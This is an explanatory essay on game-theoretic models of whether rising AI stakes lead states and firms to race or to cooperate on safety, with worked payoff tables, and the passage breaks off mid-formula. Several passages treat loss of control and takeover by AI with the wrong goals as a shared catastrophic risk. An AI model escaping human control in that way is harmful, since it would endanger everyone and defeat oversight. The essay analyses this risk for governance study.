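# Do higher AI stakes drive rivals to race or to cooperate?

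## The two readings and what each predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. A superintelligence would far surpass them. The United States and China lead AI development, and several companies have made AGI their explicit goal. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that forecasts have shortened quickly since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

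People who expect the stakes of AI to be high disagree about how rivals will respond. On the race reading, a technology that might decide who dominates makes every state and company afraid of coming second, so they speed up and skimp on safety. On the cooperation reading, a technology that might ruin everybody gives rivals a common interest in holding back, as the danger of nuclear war sometimes did for the United States and the Soviet Union.

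If the race reading holds, anyone who expects very powerful AI also has reason to expect poor safety governance, because the belief that makes safety urgent also makes leaders less willing to make sacrifices for it. If the cooperation reading holds, that inference fails, and rapid progress might even lead to better governance. Which reading is right also affects what people worried about AI should say in public. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes that dangerous contest more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears's finding that in the twentieth century, appeals to national security tended to prevail over appeals to the safety of humanity.

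### What the stakes consist of

Both readings start from the claim that the stakes are high, so the word needs taking apart.

The prize is what a state or developer gains by reaching very powerful AI first and safely. This could be faster economic growth and a military edge for a state, and is mostly profit for a company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms, each of which earns more as its own capability grows.

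The loss from coming second is how much worse off a party ends up if a rival gets there first, even when nothing goes wrong. A state might fear that a rival's AI could locate its missile submarines, leaving it without a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, but a state can still act on the fear. A company might lose its customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit falls as the other's capability rises.

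The shared danger is harm that would fall on all rivals, whoever caused it. For states, the standard example is loss of control, where a system acts in ways nobody intended and nobody can stop it. Companies face the same danger in a narrower form. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and they count no other harm to the firms. They add that firms that also cared about losses to society would hold back more readily.

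A wider gap between winner and loser can make a government both want the prize more and fear coming second more, but these are different motives. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that advocates of an American race make a defensive argument, that the United States must get there first so that an adversary does not gain a decisive military advantage. A government with only that motive could stop if it were sure that its rival had stopped, whereas one that wanted the prize for its own sake would see the rival's pause as an opportunity.

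The size of the shared danger also needs its own scale. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the winner's advantage range from 0, where coming second is no worse than winning, to 1, where the winner takes all. They set no upper limit on the harm from losing control. If that harm were capped at 1, their model would treat an uncontrolled superintelligence as no worse than subordination by a rival, which would settle much of the argument in advance.

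### Two games and the number that separates them

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses game theory to make the disagreement precise. In its model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with some probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared danger.

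Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter. If both hold back, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A country that races alone expects 8 minus the shared danger, while its cautious rival expects 4 minus the same danger. If both race, each expects 6 minus the danger. With a danger of 1, the payoffs are these, with one's own payoff first in each cell:

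| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Race** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Racing pays better whatever the rival does: 7 against 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 against 3 if it races. So both race and get 5, although both would have preferred the 6 that mutual restraint offers. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now raise the shared danger from 1 to 4 and leave everything else alone:

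| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too, getting 6 instead of 4. If the rival races, the country still does better by racing, getting 2 instead of 0. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. In each, neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

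With these numbers the switch comes when the danger passes 2. In general, Abraham and colleagues show, the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as

*c* < (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and a trust dilemma (they call it a coordination game) once *c* is larger. The right-hand side is what a country adds to its expected payoff, before counting the danger, when it races against a rival that holds back. One can also get to a trust dilemma by changing a different cell. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks, and a trust dilemma results.

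Doubling *A*, *B* and *c* together doesn't change when the inequality holds, so raising all the stakes in proportion doesn't affect whether rivals will race. That depends on whether the shared danger grows faster or slower than the gap between winning and losing.

After the switch, greater danger lets a country hold back with less confidence that its rival will do the same. In the table with a danger of 4, a country does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival will more likely than not hold back too. With a danger of 10, a little over a 20 per cent chance of the rival holding back would be enough. But in this model, no level of danger makes holding back alone the better choice, because a country that stops while its rival races faces the same danger and is less likely to come first.

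It also matters whether "holding back" means building advanced AI more slowly or not building it at all, so a slowdown and a ban may give rivals different incentives. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody always builds AGI, so restraint means a slower, safer race, and what a rival would lose by coming second still pushes it to accelerate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, assumes that mutual restraint means nobody builds superintelligence. Nobody then comes second, and the point at which the game switches depends only on the prize and on how likely and how bad a loss of control would be. Losing the race still matters in this model, but only as the penalty for trusting a rival that turns out to be racing.

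### What leaders believe about the payoffs

Leaders act on the payoffs they perceive. According to Roussel and colleagues, states decide based on how harmful they believe losing control would be, regardless of the actual harm. They could overestimate or underestimate it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence will likely dismiss it as science fiction, which would lead them to underrate the shared danger. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Meanwhile, Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which addresses the benefits of winning and the harm of coming second but omits the shared danger.

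Cooperation fails if either country doesn't take the danger seriously. Suppose that one country puts the shared danger at 4 and its rival puts it at 1. The rival sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. If the first country understands how its rival thinks, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. Abraham and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and they list differing perceptions as a topic for later work. The cooperation reading therefore requires each leader to be frightened and to know that the other is too.

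### What each reading predicts

If leaders come to expect more capable AI, the two readings imply different things about what they will do next.

| What to watch | Race reading | Cooperation reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on capability | Keeps climbing, with governments joining in | Climbs at first, then meets limits that rivals accept |
| Safety commitments | Weaken, especially when a rival is close | Hold or tighten |
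| Denial of technology, such as export controls on chips | Spreads | Eases, or becomes something to trade |
| Dealings between rivals | No deal that costs anyone much | Talks, then costly restraint, then verification |

Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, comes last because inspectors need something to inspect. This order is not firm. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation will work only if the United States and China can share information and check each other's commitments, which would put at least some verification before the restraint.

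The row on dealings between rivals is the most important, and it depends on the distinction between talk and restraint. Restraint here means giving up speed, capability or a release for the sake of safety. A summit statement that AI should remain under human control does not count. Katzke and Futerman, who favour cooperation, consider a public promise a relatively weak form of commitment, since a party that breaks it risks little more than its credibility. A hotline does not count either, because two states racing at full speed would still want to avoid a war over a misunderstood accident. It fits both readings, so it cannot help to choose between them. The same is true of dialogues, principles and safety research that slows nobody down.

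Some signs that seem stronger are also ambiguous. A developer that trails its rivals gives up little by calling for a general pause, and one that withholds a faulty product may just be protecting its business. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms. A clearer sign is a party stopping when it could have gone faster and would have gained by it.

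Racing is also ambiguous evidence. Both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma without trust produce it, so rising budgets alone cannot show which game the rivals are in. The games predict different responses when a rival credibly holds back, which is rare. The other side exploits the restraint in a prisoner's dilemma but matches it in a trust dilemma. Supporters of the cooperation reading can also explain racing by saying that leaders have not yet grasped the danger. That is a fair reply when leaders ignore the danger, but it is weaker when a leader describes the danger in detail and races anyway.

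### Who holds which view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest statement of the race reading. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he writes that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake; elsewhere he calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that it would give China an enormous advantage. Hunter Ash, a commentator on social media, argued in 2026 that the nuclear precedent fails because a state can build a bomb without using it, whereas, if the pessimists are right, building a superintelligence is the same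 as using it.

On the other side, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race seem necessary also make it too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider cooperation realistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks. Roussel and colleagues hold that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest once the state believes losing control would be harmful enough. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American developers endorsed pacing, which means slowing capability development to a speed that safety work can match.

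A few writers reject the assumption, shared by both camps, that AI rivals are in a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the situation is an arms race, since going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish party. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, contend that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. If they are right, the apparent dilemma may stem partly from a mistake about what the winner would gain.

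Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and each has a weakness. Formal models show which assumptions lead to racing and which to restraint, but not which assumptions are true. Experiments, crisis games and surveys record how people choose or say they would choose, usually with little at stake. The Cold War involved real rivals who faced a shared danger, but nuclear weapons differ from AI in ways that may matter. The conduct of governments and developers since 2023 is the most direct evidence, but it covers less than four years, during which beliefs about AI were changing fast.

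## Models in which a larger prize makes rivals cut safety

The two-country game above allows only two choices, holding back and racing. Actual developers can cut safety a little or a lot, there are more than two of them, and each has some idea of the others' progress. Several models add these features. In most of them, a party with more to gain from beating its rivals chooses less safety, which supports the race reading. How strongly they support it depends on a few easily missed assumptions.

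### How far safety falls

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can make up ground by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

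A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. (The paper describes this as close to the real situation in 2013, since research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be.) If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Winning is worth *s* to the team, because its AI works with probability *s* and the rival's success is worth nothing to it. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a point to the risk of disaster. The expected gain is therefore about *s* points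 and the expected loss half a point, so each team keeps cutting until *s* reaches one half.

Disaster then happens half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if both took every precaution. Neither team can reach 0.5 alone, because if it takes every precaution, its rival has a reason to take fewer.

With *n* teams, the safety level in this case is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

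| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each team wins less often. Each team therefore gives less weight to the disaster it would cause by winning carelessly, while a little extra speed still adds as much to its chance of winning as before. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Under those conditions, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

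### Why knowing more can make things worse

The effect of knowledge is clearest when capability counts for more. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams that know neither team's capability take every precaution, and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's.

A team that discovers it is weak will probably lose. Cutting safety improves its small chance of winning, and the added danger matters only if it wins, so it takes the risk. A team that discovers it is strong has less reason to take risks, but there is a limit to how safe it can be, so its caution does not offset the risks that weak teams take. The more capable team still wins in equilibrium, so the danger comes from races in which both teams turn out to be weak.

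When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, so the second team gets nothing from the leader's success. The second team will then set its safety 0.2 below the leader's to catch up, as long as that leaves it any chance of succeeding. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, so that the second team would have to cut its safety to zero. That leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.4. A bigger lead would also let it keep its safety higher.

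Secrecy is not always safer. For less hostile teams in a race where risk-taking counts for a lot, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as the 42 and 56 per cent in the table show. The paper also warns that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The knowledge in its model is about who is ahead, not whether a rival is keeping a promise, because no team in the model makes one.

### Whether losing is as bad as disaster

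All of the most alarming figures above assume an enmity of 1, the highest value Armstrong and colleagues consider. At that value, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's safe victory. This is a strong assumption. It might hold for a government facing an enemy that would destroy it, but it is less plausible for one American company losing to another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's win to a disaster: coming first may not be worth much more, and a disaster may damage the wider economy the firm depends on.

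Dropping the assumption changes the results a great deal. For two teams that know nothing, halving enmity cuts the risk in the table from 50 per cent to zero. When teams know something, halving enmity reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. In all three information cases, lower enmity either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would describe teams that would rather see a disaster than see a rival win.

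In this model, a larger prize can make both teams less careful even if neither becomes more hostile, because enmity is defined as the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 10 to a team, losing 2 and a disaster −10, enmity is 8/20, or 0.4. With µ at 1, two teams that know nothing then take every precaution. If the value of winning rises to 30 and the other values stay the same, enmity rises to 0.7, safety falls from 1 to 0.71 and the chance of disaster is 29 per cent.

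But if the disaster also becomes worse, at −50, enmity drops to 0.35 and both teams go back to taking every precaution. So the same model also shows how higher stakes can lead to cooperation, though measuring all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 hides this. The effect is more prominent in models that let disaster outweigh defeat. Katzke and Futerman base their trust dilemma on it, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding accumulating shared risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

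### More firms and a worse bargain

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies with limited resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

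In the model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size, where size seems to mean the number of competing firms. In a larger market, firms put so little into safety that the one that reaches AGI can expect to lose from it, yet every firm keeps racing.

An example makes this less strange. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and doom is a loss of 20 for every firm. If the chance of doom is 30 per cent, building AGI is worth 7 minus 6, a gain of 1. If new competitors raise that chance to 40 per cent, building AGI is worth 6 minus 8, a loss of 2, but a firm loses 8 if a rival builds it. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would still rather build it than let a rival do so. Dziuda gave much the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches,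 saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because some of them go to safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a market with many firms but increase it in a market with few.

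*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify these effects by modelling three companies during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 4 per cent.

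The companies depart from the common rule for two reasons. They compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan removed these one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the extra danger, and the result depends on the order. Competition accounts for more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk if it is removed first, and for 65 per cent on average over both orders. That average falls to 44 per cent if the danger of going at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

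The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, the speed he had assumed. The model thus shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to race that hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

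Gan also found that each company races harder as the number of companies grows, provided that extra companies don't add to the industry's total hazard at a given level of research. If each new company does add hazard, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. This is the third model in which more rivals usually mean more danger, and the three are built in quite different ways.

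The models differ more on what happens when one company holds back alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm credibly promises to go slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the others slow down only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company. Gan adds that whether rivals hold back at all depends on how the prize is divided.

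Although learning that a rival is close makes a team reckless, as described above, Gan finds that sharing the research itself would remove the reason to race. If every company published its findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late and leave things out.

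### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025, revised May 2026) reaches the most pessimistic result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the size of the shared danger has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI.

His model looks at the end of the race between two countries. One of them deploys first and pays the cost of doing so. If the AGI stays under control, that country takes the whole prize. If it doesn't, both countries suffer the same ruin. Let the prize be 10, the cost of deploying 1 and the chance of keeping control one half. The payoffs for two sizes of disaster are then:

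| Harm to each country from a disaster | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | −6 | −10 | 4 |
| **40** | −16 | −20 | 4 |

Doubling the disaster makes both columns worse by the same amount, so the advantage of going first doesn't change. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. With these numbers, deploying first beats following whenever the prize is above 2, but a country expects to gain from deploying only when the prize is above 22. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the suicide region, where a country deploys although it expects to lose by it. A larger disaster widens this region, and one twice as bad extends it to 42.

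This result depends on the column headed "Let the rival deploy first". The model compares going first with coming second and leaves out the case in which both countries wait. If waiting together were possible, it would be worth 0, much better than −6. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which the countries choose before the race begins. In his model, the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. His result therefore applies to a country that is sure its rival will not stop, but he does not show that a country should be sure of this.

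Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike survives, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. Tan assumes that a country that doesn't deploy AGI has no such safety, because somebody else will deploy it.

### Why small disasters might not deter anyone

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive, would not have a decisive effect by itself, though many people hope for one. Suppose an accident convinces both countries that a full disaster would mean a loss of 40 instead of 20. The advantage of deploying first is still 4, as the table shows. The accident would help only if it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

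Fear of a worse disaster might even speed up the race if each country trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 50 per cent. Each then has an added reason to deploy first, which is to keep a less careful rival from doing so. The advantage of deploying first rises from 4 to 7 with a disaster of 20, and to 9 with a disaster of 40.

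Tan treats an accident as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but overlooks that it is also evidence of how likely one is. This matters because the chance of keeping control does not cancel out. If both countries cut their estimate of that chance from one half to one quarter, the advantage of deploying first falls from 4 to 1.5, and it disappears if their estimate falls below one tenth. So even on Tan's assumptions, a frightening enough accident could deter deployment by persuading leaders that they would not get the prize. Evidence of what developers did is needed to tell whether the incidents of 2026 had this effect.

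Tan proposes two remedies, which also show what drives his result. One is to share the prize. With the numbers above and a disaster of 20, the second country would have to receive about 48 per cent of the value of a safe AGI before the first would wait as long as the two countries' joint interest requires. The other is to make whoever deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit. The full deposit would be twice the harm that a disaster does to each country. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much, but he thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

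He is ambivalent about verification, because a country that sees its rival is years away can take its time, but it may rush out something unsafe to avoid losing if it sees that its rival is about to succeed. This resembles the close race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, though there the leader cuts safety because the follower is near.

### When the race lasts for years

The game from RAND described earlier sits between these results, since it is a prisoner's dilemma only while the shared danger stays below what a country gains by racing alone. Abraham and colleagues also have a version with many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries then collect some interim return from the AI they have so far. A country gets *C* if both hold back and *F* if it races alone. When each country picks one course for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable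 if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

The large bracket is the old condition: what a country gains by racing alone, less the shared danger. The fraction in front of it grows as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in any given round. In the earlier example, racing alone added 2 to a country's payoff before counting the danger. With the same numbers, restraint is stable under these conditions:

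| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | Shared danger of 1 | Shared danger of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | Holding back earns at least 0.1 more per round | Racing earns at most 0.2 more per round |
| **50%** | Holding back earns at least 1 more | Racing earns at most 2 more |
| **10%** | Holding back earns at least 9 more | Racing earns at most 18 more |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because interim returns then matter more. That is true in the column for a danger of 1, but in the column for a danger of 4, a country would give up more interim profit to avoid an unsafe race the closer AGI is. A belief that AGI is near strengthens whichever motive was already stronger. This matters because people on both sides of the dispute tend to treat short timelines as favouring their own reading.

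Repeated rounds also let both countries agree to hold back under the threat that if either accelerates, the other will accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that cheating is visible and both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing. The threat becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because a country that cheats may win before its rival can punish it.

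### What the results depend on

In these models, whether rivals cut safety depends more on the gap between winning and losing than on the absolute size of the prize. If the loser shared fully in the benefits, enmity would be zero, Tan's suicide region would disappear and the RAND game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. A more valuable technology leads to less safety because, by assumption, most of the extra value goes to whoever comes first. RAND's researchers note, however, that a country might do better by coming second and copying.

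The models also assume that a disaster harms everyone, whoever caused it. But they differ on whether one party's restraint makes a disaster less likely, and their conclusions depend heavily on this. In the RAND game, a single racing country creates all the danger, so the other gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could be changed, and changing it could reverse the advice. In the earlier example, a country facing a racing rival adds 2 to its payoff by racing too. If a second racer added more than 2 to the danger, the country would do better to hold back. In Gan's model, each company adds to the hazard when it speeds up, so each has some reason to slow down, though less than it would have if it counted the harm to the others.

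These results also depend on timing. Armstrong and colleagues, like Tan, study an irreversible decision, so a developer cannot see what its rival does and then respond. All of these models assume that safety has a drawback, usually lost speed. A careful developer might not fall behind if safer systems were also more useful, or if an accident caused a public backlash that set back the developer responsible.

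These models do not show which assumptions fit the United States and China, or the leading companies. Nobody has measured enmity between governments. Tan's main diagram places the present race inside the suicide region, but he does not estimate the value of AGI, the harm from a disaster or the chance of keeping control. He also says that the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, when expert warnings were growing louder, is consistent with his model. The acceleration is equally consistent with a trust dilemma in which neither side trusts the other.

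These models also simplify the players, treating each as a single decision-maker with clear goals who sees the risks as its rival does, except where Tan lets each country trust itself more. Real governments have agencies that disagree, and companies have staff who can resign and investors who can panic. The models leave out these groups, which might make restraint easier or harder.

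## Models in which a shared danger makes rivals hold back

A state or company may do better to hold back, even at the risk of falling behind, if racing makes a bad enough disaster likely enough. Several models have been built to work out how much danger that would take. They make most of the same assumptions as the models in which rivals cut safety, but their results are more hopeful, mainly because they give the shared danger more weight and in some cases because rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

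### Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that even the likely winner should fear a race to superintelligence if two premises hold: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. People who want the United States to race tend to accept both premises.

One reason to hold back is the risk of war. A nuclear power that expected an American AI project to undermine its deterrent would have grounds to attack the project's data centres before it was finished. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard for something so large. Its rivals might also hold off attacking because they expected to win, but the race would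 then have to be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

The winner of the race would still be in danger, because a system able to defeat any army would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also think that so large an advantage would require a sudden jump in capability, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

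They conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. With one's own payoff first in each cell, their table is:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, but it takes little trust to resolve. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer from this that verification need not be perfect.

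Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get to a trust dilemma by steps in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, and then change one payoff at a time:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Counting the risks of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Doubting that the winner would dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
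| **Counting the benefits of cooperation and deterrence** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

These models assign a lower payoff to mutual racing because it carries several separate dangers, including a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and preventive war. Better technical control would directly remove only the danger of a takeover. The models also assign a lower payoff to racing alone, because a rival slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, so the leader might never dominate.

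Making only a mutual race worse leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, because a country still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a cautious rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the extra danger only where both countries race, but a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff in the top row that involves racing would leave 3 for mutual restraint, 2.5 for racing alone and 0.5 for a mutual race, which is already a trust dilemma. With enough shared danger, their conclusion holds without the more debatable claims about dominance and the benefits of cooperation.

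They ask readers to attach little weight to the numbers beyond their order. The order shows which game the countries are in, but not how much trust each needs in order to hold back. With the numbers in the bottom row, a country would need to see more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, three times the chance needed in Katzke and Futerman's table.

### Whether leaders would believe it

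A leader could accept both of Katzke and Futerman's premises and still want to race. They show that losing control of superintelligence would be extremely harmful if it were militarily decisive, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. A president who trusted his engineers might put the chance at one in a thousand and go ahead.

Other leaders may doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage and expect it to strengthen economies and armies gradually. They would have less reason to race for superintelligence, but also less reason to fear it, and could keep competing as they do over other technologies. Katzke and Futerman themselves judged in 2024 that mainstream American policy aimed for a general technological lead rather than a race for superintelligence.

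They also give an example in which holding back requires much more confidence in the rival's restraint than it does in their table. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that China would not build, whereas the table requires only 11 per cent. The thresholds differ because the table assigns mutual restraint a far higher payoff than any other outcome, while the government in the example only minimises its chance of ruin.

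Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country's racing also affects what its rival believes. It may persuade the rival that restraint is hopeless, even if the real payoffs would support restraint.

### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint from May 2026, try to find the point at which a state would choose to pause. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead in such things as computing power and research. It is 0 if the two are level.
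- The winner's advantage, *W*, is the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, against 1 for winning safely itself.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for each state, measured against the value of a safe win. If *C* is 5, the disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can override a difference in capability. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins.

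Each state either pauses, which removes all danger from its own AI, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. If both make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by *e*^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. Two equal states would each win half the time if both paused, but a state that raced alone would win 82 per cent of the time.

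Take equal states and a winner's advantage of 1, so that losing is worth nothing. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing too. By racing, it gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Racing pays better until *C* reaches about 1.6. If its rival races, a state gets 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C* by pausing, because it still has an 18 per cent chance of a safe win. By racing too, it gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Here racing pays better until *C* reaches about 8.9. One value of *C* from each range gives these payoffs:

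| Cost of lost control | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| **5** | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| **10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 5, each state should match its rival, which makes this a trust dilemma. At 10, each should pause even if its rival races, although the margin is tiny.

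For a racing risk of 1 − *s*, a state should pause against a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1

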